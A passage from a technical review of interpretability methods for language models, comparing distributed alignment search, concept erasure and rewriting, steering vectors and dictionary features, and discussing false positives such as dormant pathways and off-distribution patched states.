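Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods in *CausalGym* on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A typical pair of inputs is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They used each method to find a single direction from 400 training examples, then measured its effect on 100 others. Their score, the change in the log odds of the source answer over the base answer, equals the indirect effect in logits. They took the score from the highest-scoring part of the sentence at each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

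DAS had by far the largest effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it scored 9.95, compared with 3.42 for the probe, 2.91 for the difference of means, 1.81 for the first principal component and 0.01 for a random direction. But DAS can also train a direction to produce arbitrary answers. Arora and colleagues therefore report selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense, which discounts a method's effect on a control task with arbitrary labels. The probe was more selective than DAS, scoring 3.79 against 2.48, and had the highest selectivity in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

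Two years later, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected it, the scores for the difference of means and the probes rose to near the score for copying the whole state. DAS still came first on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran, but part of its lead comes from effects larger than the whole state's, which its training rewards. The published scores therefore overstate how much a researcher who has labels but no hypothesis about a causal graph loses by using a difference of means.

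### Comparing methods on known causal variables

Grammar tasks have one variable each, so they can't show whether a method separates two steps of the same computation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included a causal-variable track to test this. For multiple-choice questions, their hypothesised graph first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Two of *MIB* (2025)'s example prompts show how a pair of inputs can tell these apart:

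| Input | Choices | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A gray, B black, C white, D pink | D |
| Source | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F |

The right answer is third in the source. If a subspace carries the position, swapping that subspace should make the model answer "C", the third letter in the base prompt. If it carries the letter, the model should answer "F". With an ordinary source that used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would predict "C", so the test couldn't distinguish them.

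Mueller and colleagues searched a few token positions at every layer. The table gives their accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | Letter, colour questions | Position, colour questions | Position, ARC (Easy) | Carry, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% (100%) | 77% (91%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) |
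| Mask over neurons | 86% (100%) | 66% (73%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask over principal components | 65% (99%) | 53% (74%) | 72% (83%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 80% (99%) | 58% (65%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole state | 77% (100%) | 46% (68%) | 47% (72%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS's lead is unsurprising, because it was the only method that used the hypothesised graph to build its directions. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is more informative, because both used the same mask training and labels, so only the units differed. The autoencoder features never had a better average than plain neurons on the colour questions, ARC or addition, so the dictionary did not provide better units for these known variables. The test did not cover the best use of dictionaries, which is finding concepts that nobody had listed beforehand.

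Whole-state patching also moved the letter every time at Llama's best layer, probably because the model had already chosen the letter by that layer. The averages across layers separate the methods better, since they include layers that hold both the position and the letter.

No method did well on the carry. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a way that no linear subspace can capture. The right subspace could also be at a token position they didn't search, and a low score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. DAS's lead on this task is also uncertain. *MIB* reports 56% for DAS and 42% for the neuron mask on the carry in Gemma-2-2B, but a later table of the same baselines lists 31% for DAS and 33% for the mask.

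In the IOI task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small carry both the repeated name and its position. In a search over whole heads, three of the four fit the position best and the fourth fit the name best. Splitting the heads' outputs into subspaces with DAS improved predictions of the logit difference, more for the name than for the position. Compared with using whole heads, the mean squared error fell from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name and from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position.

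The later table comes from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an open competition that used *MIB*. One team entered the causal-variable track with two extensions of DAS that pass the rotated state through a curved function during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler version raised average accuracy on *RAVEL* from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. It did not improve on DAS for the carry (53% against 54%). The second version added a small neural network and scored about the same on *RAVEL*.

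Arad and colleagues warn that these flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method itself may learn the variable. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model. On present evidence, DAS is the best-supported choice for locating a variable a researcher can already define, and the multi-task version is preferable when other concepts have to stay fixed.

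### What dictionary circuits leave out

A swap along the directions in P loses nothing, because the chosen directions and the perpendicular ones together describe the whole state. A sparse autoencoder only rebuilds the state approximately:

state = sum of (feature activation × feature direction) + constant + error

The error is the part of the state that the dictionary fails to describe. Huang and colleagues caution that the larger the error is, the less faithful the method is to the model. They replaced the state with its rebuilt version, so later layers lost the error, including any information it held about concepts that the swap wasn't meant to change. This may explain part of the autoencoder's low score on *RAVEL*. A researcher can avoid this loss by adding only the change in the chosen features to the original base state, but any part of the concept that lies in the error then keeps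 its base value.

The same gap affects circuits built from dictionary features. In a sparse feature circuit, the parts are features at many sites instead of heads or neurons, and researchers usually score them with attribution patching. Because the rebuilt state is a sum, the estimated effect of a site splits into a sum as well:

estimated effect = sum of [change in feature × (gradient · feature direction)] + gradient · change in error

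Suppose the estimated effect of a site is 2.0. Three features contribute 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, hundreds of others add up to 0.1, and the error contributes 0.3. A circuit with the three features covers 80% of the estimated effect, and adding every other feature raises this only to 85%. The remaining 15% comes from the error, which contains parts of the mechanism that no feature in the dictionary represents.

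Feature circuits normally include the dictionary's reconstruction error as an extra node, which shows how much is missing at each site but not which concepts are missing. In tests of the whole circuit, some of the faithfulness comes from unexplained parts if the researcher keeps the error nodes, but without them the circuit may fail even though it contains every relevant feature. A circuit can therefore have perfect recall over the features in its dictionary and much lower recall over what the model uses.

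A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out. Autoencoder training typically penalises errors of the same size equally in all directions, but the output may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. The gradient term above measures this sensitivity, so it is a better guide to what a circuit misses than the average size of the error. Sparsity can also lower recall if the dictionary divides one concept among several features, because each may have too small an effect to pass the threshold for inclusion.

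Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply a similar analysis. They replace the MLP blocks with dictionary features, add error nodes, and use edges to represent the features' direct effects on one another and on the output. They can reveal intermediate concepts without a hypothesis or counterfactual labels, but each graph covers only one prompt. In their original form they also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what heads copy but not why the heads attend where they do. For IOI, this would leave out the main function of the four heads in layers 7 and 8.

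## Removing, rewriting or adding a concept

DAS needs pairs of inputs with known counterfactual answers, which are hard to construct for many concepts. Labelled sentences, such as those marked as having a singular or plural subject, are easier to collect. With labels alone, a researcher can train a probe or average the states of each class, then use the result to remove a concept from a state, rewrite it to another value, or add more of it.

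### How the edits work

Suppose a linear probe for the number of the subject uses the direction w, which has length 1, and that a positive value of w · h means the state h is singular. Projection removes what the probe reads:

new state = h − (w · h)w

A new probe can often still find the concept along other directions. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the states.
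2. Project every state so that this classifier reads zero.
3. Train another classifier on the projected states, and continue for a chosen number of rounds.

RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for all the directions at once. One side of the optimisation chooses a subspace to remove, while the other trains a linear classifier to recover the label from what remains. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a formula instead. It rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. The classes then have the same average state, so no linear classifier can do better than one that doesn't use the state. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change. All three methods target linear information, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

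AlterRep rewrites the concept instead of deleting it. It takes the classifiers from INLP, removes what they read, and then moves the state to the other side of each classifier's boundary. To make a subject plural:

new state = state after removal − α × sum of |w · h|w

Gradient-based edits use a nonlinear probe. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the probe's error for the desired value with respect to the state, then moves every entry of the state up or down by the same amount, ε, whichever reduces the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps each entry within ε of its original value.

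Steering usually means adding a fixed vector v:

new state = h + αv

The most common choice for v is the difference of class means. In a made-up example with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the edits give:

| Edit towards "plural" | New state | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Projection | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
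| Steering, v = −w, α = 3 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.0 |

Steering changes the reading by the same amount whatever its starting value. A state that started at 6 would end at 3 and still be singular, whereas AlterRep would take it to −6.

### Completeness and selectivity in BERT

Canby and colleagues compared six of these methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden. They edited the state at the verb's position to change the subject's grammatical number. They then checked whether the edit also changed the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

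The researchers used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes that evaluate the edits, and the rest for testing. Singular subjects often come with singular nouns, so a validation probe for one's number could rely on the other's. To prevent this, they chose the validation probes' training sentences so that the two grammatical numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the editing probes' training data, since most researchers would have to work with such data.

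Completeness needs a different formula for removal, because a state with the concept removed should leave the judge with no preference among the k possible values:

completeness of removal = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance(judge's estimate, equal probabilities)

Selectivity has the same formula for both kinds of edit, and reliability is the harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

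For AlterRep in the final layer, the harmonic mean is 2 × 1.0000 × 0.7162 / 1.7162, or 0.83. The table gives each method's scores at its most reliable setting. AutoAttack combines several gradient-based and search-based attacks on the probe.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear rewriting | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based rewriting | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
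| AutoAttack | Gradient-based rewriting | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based rewriting | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that after the removal, the judge still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average.

Each method has a strength setting: ε for the gradient edits, α for AlterRep, and the number of removed directions for INLP and RLACE. Raising it generally makes the edit more complete but less selective, so reliability rises at first and then levels off or falls. The gradient edits disrupted BERT's choice of verb most when ε was above its most reliable value. At that strength, they rewrote the subject's number almost perfectly but also changed the other noun's number much more than at the most reliable value. A researcher who chose the strength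 with the largest effect on the output would therefore have weak grounds for attributing that effect to the subject.

The best method also depends on the layer. The gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that the early and middle layers may store number in a curved form that a linear edit can't fully change. By the final layer, the information that determines the output has to be linearly separable, so a linear edit is enough and a more flexible one mainly causes collateral damage. The results fit this explanation but don't establish how BERT stores number. PGD and FGSM in layer 4 had the highest reliability of any method in any layer, so comparing methods only at the final layer would have been misleading.

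### Why removal scored so low

INLP, which removes a concept, had a completeness of 0.33, while AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to rewrite it, had 1.00. Canby and colleagues argue that the problem is removal itself. Rewriting "boy" as plural corresponds to a sentence about "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number. The probes used to measure completeness were not trained on such states, so their estimates for them may be unreliable.

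This explanation is plausible but incomplete. AlterRep's states need not match any real sentence either, yet the judges still classify them with high confidence. The scoring also makes removal harder, because a rewritten state gets a full score anywhere the judge assigns high confidence to the new value, while a state after removal has to land exactly where the judge assigns every value equal probability.

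The base rate could also explain some of the gap. About 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular. A judge that found no information about number might assign each subject a 70% probability of being singular, and completeness would then be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 even for a perfect removal. INLP scored well below 0.6, so the base rate can't explain all of the gap.

INLP and RLACE had higher completeness when the judges were linear, which suggests that some of the information they left behind was in a nonlinear form that linear methods don't target. The methods still ranked in the same order. A more direct test would use subjects such as "the sheep", which can be singular or plural, to show what the judges output when a real sentence gives little information about number. Canby and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results are better evidence that removal is hard to verify with a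 probe than that removal always fails.

Their results come from one small model and two properties with two values each. The selectivity of 0.72 measures only the effect on the other noun's number, and an edit might leave that unchanged while changing the tense or the topic. The judge for that noun was right only 88.4% of the time. The effect on BERT's verbs provides some support that doesn't depend on the judges. AlterRep, the most reliable method in the final layer, also reduced the model's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero, as we would expect if the model had followed the rewritten number. The comparison did not include LEACE.

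### Steering and coherent text

Researchers usually judge steering by the text the model writes. A vector for yoga might make the model mention yoga, but if it is too strong, the model may write about nothing else. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off in four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. An edit succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the output, and another language model rated how coherent the text was. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94).

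Success rose with edit strength and then levelled off, and at high strengths every method produced repetitive text. One steering vector for yoga produced an ordinary sentence about practising yoga at a moderate strength but repeated the word "initially" at a high strength. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which treat vocabulary words as the features to edit, gave the best results. They succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while keeping coherence within one point of the unedited model's average.

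The lens methods had an advantage here because they push the state towards a particular word, and the test checked for that word. But even they did worse than asking the model to write about the topic. For religion, gendered language and French, no editing method worked consistently across models. Every probe for the ten simple topics had classified its test sentences perfectly, but this didn't guarantee good steering. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes and steering vectors had picked up spurious patterns in the data.

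### Labelled directions against dictionary features

Dictionary features let researchers steer a model without labelled examples of the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with supervised methods and prompting. The benchmark gives the steered model an instruction and rates its response from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent response scores zero if it ignores the concept, and so does a response that only repeats concept words and ignores the instruction. Ratings for following instructions fell as steering became stronger.

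Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin, and dictionary features did worse than a simple difference of means. Supervised methods were also better at detecting a concept in text. But later work showed that the steering result depended partly on which features the researchers chose.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that affect the output. One feature in Gemma-2 responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another feature, in a later layer, raised the probability of "hair", and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

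Their output score measures this second role in a single run. They amplify a feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. Features in early layers mostly detected input, while features with high output scores appeared mainly in later layers. The table compares their *AxBench* results for Gemma-2-9B with the original ones. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction on labelled examples.

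| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Dictionary features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary features, new run, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Dictionary features, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' unfiltered run. They describe a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but their unfiltered run scored well above the original. Filtering also reduces coverage, because a concept whose only feature fails the test is left out of the average, while the supervised methods were scored on every concept. In a random sample of features from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60%.

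Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got similar results by relabelling the features. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. But the concepts differed from those in the original benchmark and were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher. The method also needs labelled text to find the right features, so it loses the main advantage of a dictionary.

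Choosing features by how strongly they respond to a concept is still a weak approach. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's often steered about as well. This may be because a dictionary can split one concept among several features.

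*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries as sources of steering vectors. Only two did better than a difference of means at restoring an output that had collapsed. The difference of means recovered 64.3% of the output, the best dictionary 74.7%, and principal components 68.1% to 73.4%. The same kind of dictionary, trained with three different random seeds, recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, so a test of one dictionary can be misleading.

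For a concept with good labels, the difference of means is still a sensible first choice because it takes little work and doesn't depend on a random seed. A carefully selected dictionary feature may steer better, but selecting one usually requires labels or extra tests of the output.

### Why successful steering doesn't locate a computation

Adding a vector can change an answer without changing anything the model normally uses to reach it. The residual stream carries whatever a researcher adds, so a vector that points towards the output direction for "yoga" can raise that word's logit from almost any layer. That increase wouldn't show that the layer normally determines whether the model mentions yoga.

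Different vectors can also have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionary features and the lens methods moved the state in nearly perpendicular directions even when both succeeded. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small edit, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where J contains the gradient of every logit with respect to the state. If there is a vector u for which Ju = 0, then:

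J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

The vectors v and v + u therefore have the same effect to first order, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which of them represents the concept. The proof doesn't cover large edits, where curvature matters. The two vectors are also interchangeable in general only if u satisfies the condition on every prompt.

The experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath are less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and found little difference in the output. The random vectors may have been too small to change the output much. They also compared differences of means with principal components. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but gave similar scores. This could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

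Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a more informative test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down a system's state after each one. They then used 16 directions to change one hidden bit of that state inside the model, without changing the written text. If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new value. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a value that the model went on to use rather than just a new answer.

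A steering vector built from attention-head outputs produced the target state in 64.3% of new examples in the first version. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in those 16 directions. Later layers may have converted the rest into the same information, or the vector may have worked in some other way.

Shih and colleagues also tested the same kind of vector on two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating into Spanish in Llama. The base prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and the source prompts contained correct ones. As a reference, they measured the effect of copying the source state into the last position at the chosen layer and every later layer. In Qwen, the steering vector produced 54% of the reference effect but was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two states. In Llama, it produced 82% of the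 effect and was 26 times as large as that difference. Copying the source state at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of the reference effect, and steering at the natural size also had little effect.

The researchers picked these two settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common the mismatch is. But in both settings, a researcher who relied on steering would have identified a layer where the model's own state at that position had almost no effect on the answer.

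## Checking that an effect is the model's own

Swapping a subspace, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. The output alone doesn't reveal this kind of false positive. It can happen even though a swap only copies values that the model produced on another input, which makes swapping seem safer than steering.

### A dormant pathway in three neurons

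Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small network that shows how this happens. It has one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

neuron 1 = input

neuron 2 = 0

neuron 3 = input

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

The output always equals the input, and the information travels through neuron 3. Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but never varies. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the possible swaps give:

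| What the researcher copies | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction in the fifth row lies halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The two runs differ along this direction only because neuron 1 differs between them, but copying the difference moves both neurons by 2. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 2, so the output rises by 4. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the direction carries the input, although neuron 3 never changed.

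### Name position and factual recall

MLP blocks in transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task. MLP block 8 lies between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the heads that copy the right name, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in that block's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% means the right name's logit is no longer higher than the other name's.

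| What they patched | MLP block 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The effect of the direction in the residual stream changed only slightly when its disconnected part was removed. Every direction in the residual stream connects to something later in the model, so "disconnected" here means not affecting the queries of the three main name-copying heads, which is why removing that part still had a small effect. The residual-stream direction also closely resembled the direction to which those heads'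 attention is most sensitive, with a cosine of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions.

The researchers tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result. In their most convincing control, they replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers, which removed anything the block had learned about name position. They could still find a direction, and it had an even stronger effect than the original one.

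The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along DAS directions in single MLP blocks could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect, and patching the whole activation had a negligible effect.

This also bears on editing facts. The 2022 study that introduced causal tracing also introduced ROME, which changes a fact by slightly updating one MLP block's output weights. Makelov and colleagues could closely match ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening along one direction. Without the disconnected part, that intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. This may explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit can succeed by creating a new route to the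 answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Wu and colleagues as preferring to read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure".

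Makelov and colleagues concede that calling the direction an illusion assumes that the original neurons are the right units. If we rotate the axes of the three-neuron network, the "illusory" direction takes the place of neuron 3, and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair. They also accept that MLP block 8 might contain two directions that both carry name position and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect survives random weights. Their argument also implies that almost every MLP block between two communicating heads would contain such a pair, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks took part.

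Whether the direction is an illusion depends on what the researcher claims about it. If the claim is that changing this direction can change the answer, the effect is real. But the −8% for the whole block, which doesn't depend on our choice of axes, is strong evidence against the claim that MLP block 8 normally passes the name's position to later layers. Even if we accept the reply, I think a successful subspace swap doesn't show that the component normally passes on the information.

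### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Intervening on the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than intervening on the entire residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). This seems odd, since the entire stream includes everything along that direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain it with the same linear approximation that attribution patching uses. If w is the gradient of the output measure and the change in the state splits into two perpendicular parts, then to first order:

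effect of the whole = w · (part + rest) = effect of the part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review. Copying the entire last state before the output gives the total effect, T. Copying only the part of that state along a direction learned by DAS gives 3.0 T, so the rest must contribute about 1.0 T − 3.0 T = −2.0 T.

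An invented state with only two numbers has the same proportions. Suppose the source input changes the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the change is (1, 0). The output's gradient is (1, 4.9), so the whole change has an effect of 1. A learned direction of (0.77, 0.63) splits it as follows:

| What the researcher copies | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | (0.6, 0.49) | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 |
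| The rest | (0.4, −0.49) | 0.4 − 2.4 = −2.0 |
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1.0 |

The second number is the same in both runs, but the learned direction moves it by 0.49, and the output is very sensitive to that number. The rest has a negative effect only because it moves the number back. We shouldn't infer from the −2.0 that the model has a separate mechanism suppressing the answer.

The largest possible effect comes from the direction halfway between the change in the state and the gradient. If all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that:

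largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle across their tasks with two possible answers was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3. At 90°, the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still has one. This is another example of the dormant pathway, where the change in the state is the disconnected part and the gradient is the dormant part.

### What happens when only the objective changes

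Whether DAS finds such a direction depends on its training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS with different objectives from the same starting directions, again on the last state before the output.

| Objective | What it rewards | Result on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A higher probability for the source answer | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
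| CDAS | Matching the source run's whole distribution | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model |
| Squared error | Matching each pair's total effect | Median distance of 3.0% from T |

With cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, the effect was above T in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. Since the model and the starting directions stayed the same, most of the excess over T must come from the objective.

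Testing on new pairs doesn't necessarily reveal this. With new templates for the two-name IOI task, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 13 models tested. A direction that pushes every pair too far will usually do the same to pairs that weren't used to train it.

The researchers also measured learned effects inside six smaller models, at 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significantly positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T. When the researchers trained DAS to match the whole state's own effect at each site, it came close.

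Much of the excess inside the models arises through attention. A learned direction can make a later head attend to a position that would otherwise get little weight. Freezing the attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the summed excess but kept 90% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things with any learned effect:

1. The effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Since a site may matter only in combination with another, they also measure how much it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger figure.
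2. The ratio of the learned effect to that reference, with a confidence interval. If the ratio is above 1, they attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. Whether the reference itself is above zero. If it isn't, they don't count the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. At a site inside the model, all this takes at most five altered forward passes per pair. For sentences like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", the results in Qwen2.5-0.5B include these, as multiples of T:

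| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The learned effect is larger for "cherished" at layer 10 than for "sweet" at either layer, but the model's own state at "cherished" accounts for only about an eighth of that effect.

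The comparison covers only the size of an effect, so it can miss an illusion whose effect is a normal size. In the three-neuron network, intervening on either the illusory direction or the whole state changes the output from 1 to 5, so the ratio of the two effects is exactly 1.

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the state before swapping part of it. A more flexible map might find variables that the model stores in a curved form, but it also makes false positives more likely. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map can align a network with any algorithm. As Tanyel and Ayvaz summarise the result, causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, becomes vacuous if the map is unrestricted.

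The earlier addition example suggests why. If the model has a carry variable, removing the carry from 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82. An unrestricted map could work out both addends from the state, calculate the carry itself, and return the state the model normally has for 17 + 65. The model would then answer 82, as predicted, even if it had no carry variable. The map's calculation would have caused the change, even though the model normally produces every state involved.

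High interchange intervention accuracy from a flexible map is therefore weak evidence on its own. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents false positives caused by that flexibility, but others can still occur. For example, patching a single direction found by DAS can have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

### States the model never produces

Swapping parts of two normal states can also create an abnormal one. Suppose a model's states always lie inside a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside, about 0.91 from the centre. Combining the first number of the first point with the second number of the second point gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre. This state is outside the circle and never occurs in the model, although each of its numbers is normal by itself.

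Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that the same thing happens with any set of normal states, circular or not, unless the set is a box aligned with the axes. Patching coordinates between enough pairs of states will produce some results outside the set. They also examined three common methods in real models: patching along a difference of means, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. With all three, the altered states differed more from normal states than normal states differed from each other.

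This doesn't make the methods invalid. A divergence v is harmless to the next computation if the weight matrix W ignores it:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

A divergence is also harmless if later layers respond only to a value's sign and the patch makes a positive value larger than usual. But whether a divergence is harmful can depend on the claim. If v changes an intermediate step but not the final answer, it doesn't affect a claim about the answer, but it could mislead someone studying that step.

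Harmful divergences activate hidden pathways, which may produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism or cause a change in behaviour that the test prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a penalty to DAS training that keeps patched states closer to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. But the penalty reduces all divergence, so we can't use it to identify which successful interventions had relied on a hidden pathway.

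### Testing detectors on planted pathways

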